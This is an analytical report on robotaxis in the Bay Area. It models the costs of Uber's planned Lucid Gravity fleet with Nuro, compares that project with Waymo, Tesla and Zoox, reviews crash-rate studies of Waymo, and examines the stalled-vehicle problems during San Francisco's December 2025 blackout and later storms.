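Increasing a car's working day from 5 to 10 hours saves 92 cents per passenger mile, while going from 10 to 15 saves only 22 cents. The last five hours may not save anything, since a car has fewer customers nearby late at night. If 15-hour days raised the empty share to 50%, the cost would be $2.18 per passenger mile, more than in the 10-hour case.

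Ten hours is a demanding but plausible target. Electrek reported that Waymo was completing roughly 500,000 paid trips a week in the spring with more than 3,000 cars, or up to 24 trips per car per day. The Gravity in the example would carry passengers for 120 miles a day, which is also 24 trips if they average five miles each. A new service with a small area and no freeways would probably take a while to reach that rate.

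#### Which assumptions matter most

Each row below changes one assumption in the 10-hour case, which costs $2.04 per passenger mile.

| Change | Cost per passenger mile |
| --- | --- |
| 30% of miles empty instead of 40% | $1.75 |
| $50,000 vehicle | $1.86 |
| Nuro's fee of 30 cents per mile | $2.29 |
| One remote worker for every 5 cars | $2.54 |
| Vehicle and sensors last 150,000 miles | $2.72 |

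Lucid (2026) plans a starting price below $50,000 for the Midsize, and Uber's Dara Khosrowshahi expects the model to lower the cost of each ride. In this calculation, the cheaper car would save only 18 cents per passenger mile. Cutting the share of empty miles from 40% to 30% would save more, and Uber might do that by sending human drivers to distant pickups.

Lucid argued in 2025 that its efficient motors and backup steering and brakes would lower operating costs and keep cars in service. In this example, a rival car that used 20% more electricity would cost only about 3 cents more per passenger mile. Reliability matters more, since a car that spent one day in ten in the workshop would cost about 7 cents more.

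The cost of remote assistance is harder to estimate because Nuro hasn't disclosed how often its cars need help. If one worker can look after only five cars instead of 20, the cost per mile rises by 50 cents, almost three times what the cheaper Midsize would save.

The vehicle's price may also be lower than what Lucid spends to build it. If so, PIF and Lucid's other investors are covering the difference, which lowers Uber's cost per mile. That could help Uber for a few years, but it would be a poor basis for a fleet of 35,000.

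#### Compared with Waymo and a human driver

Waymo and Uber don't publish costs on this basis, so any comparison requires more assumptions. Waymo uses its own driving software and pays no outside developer a fee, but it still has to recover its development costs. Setting Nuro's fee to zero in the example would lower the cost to $1.79, but this isn't an estimate for Waymo because its vehicles and staffing are different.

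Cost per hour on the road is the useful figure for comparing the Gravity with a human driver. A driver who supplies, charges and cleans the car covers many of the costs in the table. At 10 hours a day, the Gravity costs about $24 an hour, so it is cheaper only if Uber would otherwise pay the driver more than $24 an hour before the driver's expenses.

A human driver who also averages 20 mph with 40% empty miles carries passengers for 12 miles an hour. If Uber pays the driver $35 an hour, the ride costs $2.92 per passenger mile and the Gravity is almost a third cheaper. At $20 an hour, the human-driven ride costs $1.67 per passenger mile and the Gravity is more expensive. Uber also generally pays drivers by the trip, so it doesn't pay for their cars when they sit idle overnight, but it has to pay for a Gravity even when it's parked.

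The Gravity could therefore save Uber money where drivers are expensive and demand is steady. But it has no large built-in cost advantage, and a high fee from Nuro or too few vehicles per remote assistant could erase the savings.

### Will Uber buy 35,000 cars?

The best argument for the order is that Uber invested more and ordered more after it had nine months to watch Lucid deliver test cars and Nuro drive them. Khosrowshahi said in April that both partners were "executing extremely well". Electrek called the order by far Uber's biggest bet on autonomous driving, well beyond the usual pilot program. Lucid has the factory space, and a fleet customer could give it the steady demand it has struggled to find among private buyers.

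In the spring, Electrek doubted that big commitments on paper meant much before Nuro had publicly shown that its cars worked without a safety driver. The November tests only partly resolve that doubt, because the companies haven't published any results.

Lucid's finances are a stronger reason for doubt. The promise to buy 25,000 Midsize cars costs Uber little until production starts, and its conditions give Uber several ways to withdraw if Lucid struggles. Lucid would also find it awkward to enforce the contract because Uber is a major shareholder and its main robotaxi customer. Uber's $500 million is a large sum, but it would buy only about 6,100 Gravitys at the consumer starting price.

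The 10,000 Gravitys look achievable if the service works and PIF keeps funding Lucid, because the car already exists and the factory has spare capacity. The Midsize order is closer to an option than a firm order, since Lucid has to finance, finish and launch the ordinary version before it can build the robotaxi.

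## Waymo, Tesla and Zoox in the Bay Area

Three companies already carry passengers in the Bay Area, where Uber plans to launch the Gravity. Waymo charges for rides in cars with no driver. Tesla also charges, but a human sits in the driver's seat. Zoox offers free driverless rides. The table compares them with Uber's project as of early December 2026.

| | Uber, Nuro and Lucid | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
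| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver in the car | None in the tests announced in November | None | Yes | None |
| Open to the public | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fares | No | Yes | Yes | Not in California |
| Bay Area territory | Driverless tests in four suburbs | San Francisco, the Peninsula and San José, with permission for all nine counties | Bay Area | Parts of San Francisco |
| Fleet | About 100 test cars, some of them in Houston | About 4,500 nationwide | Unknown | Unknown |
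| State permits | DMV driverless testing, CPUC Drivered Pilot | DMV deployment, CPUC Driverless Deployment | CPUC charter-party permit, DMV testing with a driver | DMV driverless testing, CPUC pilot for free rides |
| Vehicle | Lucid Gravity | Jaguar I-Pace and Ojai van | Tesla Model Y | Zoox's own vehicle, without a steering wheel |
| App | Uber | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |

### Waymo

In October 2018 Waymo received California's first permit to test cars without a driver. It limited the tests to Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos, Los Altos Hills and Sunnyvale because "we know this area well", as Hawkins reported in *Waymo fully driverless car permit california dmv* (2018). Nuro is now testing in four of these five places.

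Waymo needed almost five more years to get permission to charge for driverless rides, which the CPUC granted in August 2023 for San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. Some of that delay was regulatory, since the CPUC didn't create the permit until November 2020. By comparison, Uber, Nuro and Lucid hope to go from their first driverless tests to paid rides in about four months.

Until November 2025, the DMV restricted Waymo in Northern California to the San Francisco Peninsula and San José, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Nuro's four test cities are within that area, so the Gravity will have a driverless competitor from its first day.

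In August 2026 the CPUC greatly expanded the area where Waymo may charge for rides, to 18 counties, including all nine in the Bay Area, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties*. Waymo promised to expand gradually, because new territory also needs depots, chargers and maps. In October it added nearly 250 square miles within a week across the Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

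#### Rides

The best recent figures come from the quarterly data Waymo must give the CPUC. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was its busiest month in the state and 50% above September 2025. Growth has slowed since the spring, and September's weekly average was only about 8% above the weekly peak in April. The CPUC redacts the number of trips in each neighborhood, so outsiders can't separate Bay Area rides from those in Los Angeles.

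Waymo aims to give a million rides a week nationwide by the end of 2026. If California stayed at its September level, other states would have to provide about 643,000 of them. In April, Waymo was giving about 500,000 rides a week, roughly 330,000 of them in California and 170,000 elsewhere. Rides outside California would have to almost quadruple between April and December. Waymo has opened several new cities since April, so this isn't impossible, but the California figures alone give little reason to expect it.

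In August Electrek put Waymo's total at more than 20 million trips. September added another 1.5 million in California alone.

#### Cars

Electrek's August figure of roughly 3,000 cars was already out of date. Waymo had recalled 3,871 cars in June, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026), and it recalled 4,488 in November, according to Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026). A recall can include cars that aren't yet in service, but the November figure fits the estimate of 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). A fivefold increase would bring the fleet to between 20,000 and 22,500.

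Waymo doesn't disclose how many of these cars are in the Bay Area, but Herger counted about 98 Jaguars and 102 Ojais at one San Francisco depot on October 7 (*Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, 2026). That is about twice as many cars as Nuro's whole engineering fleet, which Nuro divides between California and Texas.

The Ojai is a van with Waymo's sixth-generation driving system. Waymo told the CPUC that "Ojai" was a new name for its Zeekr vehicle. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that any Waymo rider in San Francisco, Los Angeles or Phoenix has been able to ride in one since August. Electrek reported that Waymo had almost 1,000 new Ojais waiting in Arizona.

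#### No freeways for now

Freeway driving should be Waymo's biggest practical advantage over the Gravity, but Waymo has lost it for now. On November 11 the DMV barred its driverless cars from California's freeways after several drove into construction zones. The restriction will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every other market too, though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV has not given a date for lifting the restriction.

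A Waymo trip from Mountain View to San Francisco now uses the same slow surface streets that a Gravity would, though the Gravity would still have to stop at the city limits.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides once in 2026, from May until the end of July, which gives some idea of how much those rides matter. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June, before jumping in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincides with the pause, but this is weak evidence because the pause had already begun by June and freeway rides were returning in August. The average ride also got longer in the third quarter, from 3.93 miles to 4.25, although freeways were available for only part of the quarter. Hubbard thinks airport trips and a larger service area may have contributed.

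Waymo keeps most of its business without freeways. This is good news for Uber because it means a surface-street service in the Bay Area can attract a lot of riders. It also means Uber shouldn't expect many of Waymo's customers to switch to the Gravity because of the freeway ban.

#### What Waymo's figures suggest about the Gravity's costs

In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, 47.9% of them without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it found riders, sent empty cars into new territory before opening it, or positioned its fleet badly while its freeway service was only partly restored.

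The earlier estimate of $2.04 per passenger mile for the Gravity assumed that 40% of its miles would be empty. At Waymo's 47.9%, the cost would be $1.22 / (1 − 0.479), or about $2.34 per passenger mile. If the largest operator in the state can't get its share of empty miles below this, 40% may be optimistic for a newcomer. But some of Waymo's empty driving may be preparation for new areas, and Uber can reduce its robotaxis' empty miles by leaving distant pickups to human drivers.

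Remote assistance looks more manageable. Waymo reported 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a car, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a Gravity driving 200 miles a day would need help about once a day. One worker looking after 20 cars over a ten-hour day would handle about two stops an hour, so the staffing assumed in the cost estimate seems reasonable for a normal day. But requests can come all at once, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when they exceeded what Waymo's remote team could handle. Nuro has not disclosed its rate, which could easily be higher than Waymo's at this stage.

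### Tesla

Tesla's Bay Area service is legally a chauffeured car service. Passengers order paid rides in a Model Y through Tesla's app. A trained driver sits behind the wheel, while the car may steer, accelerate and brake using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system.

Tesla needs only a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC for its Bay Area service, the same kind that a limousine company holds. Companies with the CPUC's separate permits for self-driving cars must file safety reports and quarterly data, which is how the public knows how many rides Waymo gives. Tesla doesn't have to file them. In March 2026, Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director, said that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," according to Electrek.

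#### What Tesla and Waymo disagree about

Tesla agrees with Tsen about the service's legal status. Tesla (2026) told the CPUC in February that cars with Level 2 systems should stay outside the agency's self-driving programs. It cited California's definition of an autonomous vehicle, which excludes cars that can't drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator".

Waymo and Tesla disagree about what Tesla should have to tell its passengers. Waymo asked the CPUC to stop carriers from calling a Level 2 service "driverless", "self-driving" or a "robotaxi". Tesla replied that California already bans misleading advertising, that the DMV can enforce the ban, and that a rule on names would go beyond the CPUC's authority over self-driving cars.

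Waymo also wanted carriers to get a passenger's consent before every trip in a car with a Level 2 system. Tesla supports advance notice and says its terms of service already provide it when a customer signs up. It would also have the driver respect a request for manual driving at the start of the ride. But it opposes asking for consent each time, because the Level 2 standard lets the driver decide when to switch the system on. It also says consent could be hard to get from a passenger with a disability or one whose first language isn't English.

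Tesla seems right about its legal status, but its case for using the name "Robotaxi" is weaker. A passenger who books a ride under that name can reasonably expect the car to be a robotaxi, and few people read terms of service. Existing advertising law can deal with this only if someone brings a case, whereas the rule Waymo wants would settle the question beforehand. Waymo would benefit from that rule, though, because it would be one of the few companies allowed to use the word. Tesla has a better argument on consent, because a notice on the screen would tell passengers what they need to know without a conversation at the curb.

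Tesla pointed out in the same filing that its cars completed all their rides during the December 2025 blackout, when Waymos stopped in traffic lanes and intersections. This is a fair argument for having a driver in the car, but little evidence that Tesla's software would have managed alone.

#### The driverless permit Tesla doesn't have

The DMV told InsideEVs in May that it had received no new application from Tesla for driverless testing. Tesla still had no driverless testing permit as of the DMV's November 5 list, though it may have applied since May.

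Tesla hadn't applied for a driverless permit by May. The permit would bring reporting duties that Tesla now avoids and require it to defend a safety case for a car with only cameras. These requirements are a more likely explanation for why it hadn't applied than the DMV's 50,000-mile minimum. Miles from Tesla's paid rides probably don't count toward that minimum, because Tesla maintains that its Level 2 cars are not autonomous vehicles, but a large fleet could drive the distance within days.

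#### Texas and Nevada

Tesla runs cars without drivers in Texas. It says its autonomous service in Austin began in June 2025, and some of the service's remote support staff work in the Bay Area. In May 2026 InsideEVs put the number of unsupervised cars in Austin at only "a few". Tesla had launched its service in Dallas and Houston by the time of its first-quarter report, according to IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026). The same article reports that Tesla began building the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, in April, and that paid robotaxi miles nearly doubled in the first quarter. The starting mileage is undisclosed, so it is hard to judge the size of the service from that increase.

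Nevada, unlike Texas, has set a number for how many driverless cars Tesla and Waymo may run. In August the state's transportation authority authorized Tesla to run up to 5,000 in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, in the first 12 months of its permit. Waymo may run up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Tesla's limit, at least, reflects what the company asked for, not how many cars it has ready. In neighboring California, Tesla still needs a human behind the wheel of every car.

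Nuro can now legally test on California's public streets with nobody in the car, which Tesla cannot. But Tesla has paying customers in the Bay Area, and Uber will get a better idea of how the Gravity compares with a driverless Tesla in Houston.

### Zoox

Zoox designed its vehicle solely as a robotaxi. It is boxy and has no steering wheel or brake pedal. Passengers sit facing one another because nobody needs to watch the road.

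Unlike Waymo and Uber, Zoox needed an exemption from NHTSA for this design, because US safety standards assume that a car has controls for a human driver. It got one in August 2025 that allowed demonstrations but not paid rides. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox the first commercial exemption for a vehicle of this kind. Zoox can now deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

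A federal exemption doesn't replace state permits. Zoox planned to begin charging in Las Vegas in August and in other markets once it had met the states' requirements. It opened its first airport service in September (Williams, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*, 2026). Its rides in San Francisco were still free that month, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

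Zoox would need the same two deployment permits as Nuro to charge for driverless rides in California, and it doesn't appear to have received them. It is still further along than Uber, because members of the public already ride in its cars without a driver, while Uber hasn't yet put its own employees in a driverless Gravity. If it applied now, Zoox could support its passenger safety plan with experience from two cities.

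The Gravity faces fewer federal restrictions because it is an ordinary car with self-driving equipment added. It needs no exemption for missing controls and is not subject to the federal cap of 2,500 vehicles a year. This matters more for Uber's later plans than for the launch, since Uber has ordered tens of thousands of cars. The advantage may not last, because NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for steering wheels and manual brake pedals in driverless cars.

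Zoox and the Gravity won't compete directly at first, because Zoox operates in parts of San Francisco and the Gravity will start about 30 miles to the south. Kothari reports that Uber also has a deal to put Zoox's vehicles in its app in certain cities.

### How far behind is Uber's project?

Waymo is ahead of the Uber, Nuro and Lucid robotaxi. It began charging for driverless rides in the Bay Area in 2023, so a launch in March 2027 would put Uber more than three and a half years behind. Waymo's national fleet is about 45 times the size of Nuro's engineering fleet. It gives about 357,000 rides a week in California, while the Gravity has not yet carried a paying customer.

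If a hundred Gravitys each gave 24 rides a day, roughly the most that Waymo's cars were averaging in the spring, they would provide 16,800 rides a week, or about 5% of Waymo's September volume in California. Matching that volume would take about 2,125 cars. Uber hopes to have just over 2,000 driverless vehicles from all its partners, in all its cities, by the end of 2027. Even if all of them were Gravitys in California, Uber would only just reach Waymo's volume from more than a year earlier.

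A shortage of cars won't hold Uber back. Waymo's vehicle count rose by 617 between its June and November recalls, and Lucid could build that many in under three weeks at its third-quarter pace. Uber's partners have far more trouble getting permits and showing that the cars are safe enough to justify them.

Uber's project trails Zoox and Tesla by much less than it trails Waymo. Zoox already carries the public without a driver, which Uber's project does not, but neither charges fares in California. Tesla charges fares but has no driverless permit. Uber could plausibly be ahead of both in the Bay Area by the middle of 2027 if the DMV and the CPUC approve the Gravity before Zoox gets its permits.

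#### Waiting times

Uber hasn't offered the Gravity to the public, so nobody can measure how long its customers will wait. A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the size of the service area. If *n* free cars sit at random points in an area *A*, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is

*d = ½ √(A/n)*

The table assumes that the driving route is 30% longer than the straight line and that the car averages 20 mph. The four test cities cover about 65 square miles, and Santa Clara and San Mateo counties together cover about 1,740.

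| Service area | 10 free cars | 50 free cars | 250 free cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four test cities | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Both counties | 26 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |

The two-county figures are too pessimistic, since much of that land is hills where hardly anyone calls a taxi, but the general pattern should hold. Because the wait falls with the square root of the number of free cars, Uber needs four times as many to halve it. With ten free Gravitys, it could offer good service in four suburbs but very poor service across two counties.

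A passenger's wait in downtown Mountain View depends on how many free cars are nearby, and Waymo's 4,000 cars elsewhere don't shorten it. This gives Uber a strong reason to start small, because it could come close to Waymo's waiting times in a few suburbs long before its fleet came close to the size of Waymo's. At busy times, though, Uber might need a fleet of 50 to keep ten cars free.

#### Prices

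Uber hasn't announced fares for the Gravity, so they can't yet be compared with Waymo's. If Uber follows its Austin arrangement, the relevant comparison will be between Waymo's fares and ordinary Uber fares. Tips could also affect what riders pay, because someone who would tip a human driver $3 on a $15 trip saves that money in any robotaxi.

Zoox's free rides in San Francisco can't affect the Lucid Gravity while the Gravity stays in the suburbs. Tesla is a more serious competitor on price. It supplies its own cars and software, and it can accept losses on the service because the service also advertises them. But until Tesla gets a driverless permit, it has to pay a driver for every hour of service, so it can't make the main saving expected from robotaxis.

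#### What the app could add

Uber's app has its biggest advantage when robotaxis can't run, because it also offers cars with human drivers, which Waymo's app doesn't. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on November 18 because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later, the day before Uber's announcement, Waymo paused service in San Francisco again because of a storm and unusually high tides, as St. Clair reported in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026).

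Waymo chose to stop in such weather, though the DMV lets it drive in rain, fog and even hail. Nuro's permit is stricter, so the Gravity would have to stop earlier and more often. But if Uber switches to human drivers smoothly, many passengers will hardly notice. Uber can also send a human driver for freeway trips, such as from Palo Alto to the airport on Route 101, while Waymo has to keep to surface streets.

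This advantage has limits. Most people can install both apps in a few minutes, so Waymo doesn't need to be available every day to keep a customer. Some riders also choose a robotaxi because they want to be alone in the car or trust the driving more, so a human driver is not a substitute for them.

#### What the car could add

The Gravity's range and charging speed will be less useful in daily service than they seem on paper. Kothari writes that the ordinary version can go up to 450 miles on a charge, and suggests that fewer charging stops could keep the robotaxi earning for longer. But a robotaxi that drives 200 miles a day would use less than half of that range, and it could recharge at night when demand is low. The extra range would help most on unusually busy days, or if Uber had to send its cars a long way to a depot.

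The Gravity's comfort may matter more. It is a luxury SUV with three rows of seats, so Uber could charge a premium for it or use it for families and airport trips. But Waymo's Ojai van can also carry people with luggage.

The app looks like much the stronger of the two advantages, but it belongs to Uber rather than to the project as a whole. Uber could offer the same backup with almost any developer's robotaxi. If Zoox gets its fare permits before Nuro does, the first paid driverless Uber in the Bay Area might be a Zoox vehicle rather than a Lucid.

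## Crashes and breakdowns in driverless fleets

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Outsiders can therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

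### How often Waymo's cars crash

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint by IIHS researchers. It compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. It excludes freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet use. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

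The table gives Waymo's rate divided by the human rate. If the 95% interval includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate / human rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Waymo hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
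| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Waymo's cars hardly ever ran into the car ahead. The study has too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to show much about either.

The result depends heavily on a judgment about which crashes to count. Waymo had to report even tiny scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers don't tell the police about roughly half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read each report and kept only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, which left 64 of 372 driverless Waymo crashes. Counting all 372 would have put Waymo's rate at 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate.

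Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers were wrong about 139 of the 308 crashes they dropped. Across all companies, NHTSA's records mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged too minor to include. Adding back 16% of Waymo's dropped crashes would still leave its crash rate 44% below the human rate.

#### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less frequent. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

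The larger sample is most useful for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and 9 that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected.

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports the biggest improvement at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (interval 87% to 99%) over 56.7 million miles.

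Waymo has also called its cars "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The claim matches Waymo's figures for serious injuries and for pedestrians, but its rate for all injury crashes is five to six times lower than the human rate.

#### Why the San Francisco results differ

IIHS researchers found that Waymo's overall crash rate in the San Francisco area was only 35% lower than the human rate, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Part of the gap arises because the 35% covers all crashes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figure is 76%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the 35% might also reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. The data fit this explanation, since injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes on record in the San Francisco area but only 29% in Phoenix. Police records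 in San Francisco therefore probably omit a larger share of minor crashes than those in Phoenix.

The two sources also use different human benchmarks. The IIHS researchers used 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, the average for the whole urban area. Waymo uses 6.71, after raising the human rate to allow for unreported injuries and giving more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they strongly affect the result. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 47% below the IIHS benchmark. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because its rate includes injuries that never reach the police.

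Any future figures for the Gravity will raise the same problem. Human drivers generally crash less often in suburbs than in dense city centers, so a Gravity in Los Altos should face a stricter benchmark than a Waymo in downtown San Francisco.

### Objections to the comparisons

The most obvious reason to be suspicious of Waymo's figures is that the company produced them itself. Waymo lets anyone download the crash list and mileage behind them, and the IIHS researchers reached a similar result with a different method. But the researchers still relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that the operators write.

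Those descriptions may be slanted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read the reports from all operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the text in only 7. Insurance claims avoid this problem because they don't depend on the operator's account. In a study led by the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over about 25 million miles. Waymo worked with Swiss Re on the study, so it isn't fully independent either.

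#### Drunk drivers and old cars

The human average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted, and people who drive cars without modern safety features. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". The Swiss Re study partly addresses the difference in car age, because Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models.

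Researchers can't easily calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive. But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if excluding the worst drivers cut the human injury rate by about 80%, which seems implausible.

#### Empty cars

Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Jang estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in crash severity between automated and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags fell about as much as crashes that caused injuries. This reply addresses the number of crashes well, but a crash is still less likely to injure someone when the car is empty.

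Empty driving also adds traffic for each ride. If 47.9% of miles are empty, as in Waymo's latest California data, its national rate works out to about 1.29 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is still 66% below Waymo's human benchmark, though the gap is smaller than when all miles are counted.

#### Easy roads and too few miles

Critics also note that Waymo's cars stay on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparisons with human drivers account for this fairly well by using human crashes from the same areas and excluding freeways, but they don't measure how Waymo's cars perform on freeways or in snow.

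Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to measure deaths separately. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says that would take a billion miles. At the human rate in the IIHS data, cars would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so a few more or fewer would change the result a lot.

### The San Francisco blackout

Crash rates exclude failures that don't involve a collision, such as a robotaxi stopping in front of an ambulance. The clearest example came on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

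Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point, according to a filing by Waymo (2026). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for it before going. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, Waymo said in a statement reposted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025).

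Waymo reported no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above normal, the answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo hasn't said how many requests came in or how many people were answering them, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Ten workers who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait seven and a half minutes. In practice, the stopped cars also cause traffic jams, which can be hard for other robotaxis to navigate and lead to more requests.

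#### What happened to emergency crews

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so someone had to retrieve the car in as many as 64 cases. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

In its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In one, a disabled Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Stopped Waymos also blocked seven transit vehicles, one for 41 minutes.

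Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

Waymo at first refused to tell regulators how many of its cars had stopped, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the totals three weeks later. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) complained that Waymo still hadn't said how long the stops lasted or how many cars had stalled at intersections. Shorter stops can also cause long backups when traffic lights are out.

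#### What broke, and what Waymo changed

Perception mostly worked in Waymo's cars, which recognized thousands of dark traffic signals. The main failure was in remote assistance. When its fleet was smaller, Waymo had designed the cars to request confirmation from remote staff, but it had too few of them to answer when hundreds of cars had the same problem at once. Operations also failed. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its buildings had lost power, but it kept offering rides for almost three more hours.

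Waymo has since added an alarm that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out for the cars there, so that they request help less often. This should shorten the queue, but more cars will enter dark intersections without a human check. The taxi alliance cited online reports of Waymos driving through dark intersections without stopping. Those reports are weak evidence, but they describe the kind of mistake to watch for now.

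San Francisco asked the state to make robotaxi companies

- write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets
- consult local agencies about the plans and test them in joint exercises
- tell local agencies where, when and for how long cars get stuck
- update the plans when their fleets or service areas grow

These requests seem reasonable, especially the one for joint exercises. A company can't easily test alone whether a fire dispatcher can reach its staff when hundreds of cars are stuck. Missy Cummings of George Mason University also said the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

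Nuro stages traffic light failures on its closed course in Las Vegas to test how a single car handles a dark signal. These tests don't show whether its remote staff could cope with a hundred cars needing help at once, and a blackout that also took down the mobile network could stop all of its cars. California's new 30-second limit for answering emergency calls should help if Nuro, and later perhaps Uber, has enough people on duty.

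### Holiday crowds and flooded streets

Waymo's cars soon got stuck in situations that the blackout fix didn't address. Stalled Waymos contributed to severe gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California's transportation secretary for statewide rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

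On November 18, 2026, several Waymo robotaxis got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. One blocked the intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused service around 11 a.m.

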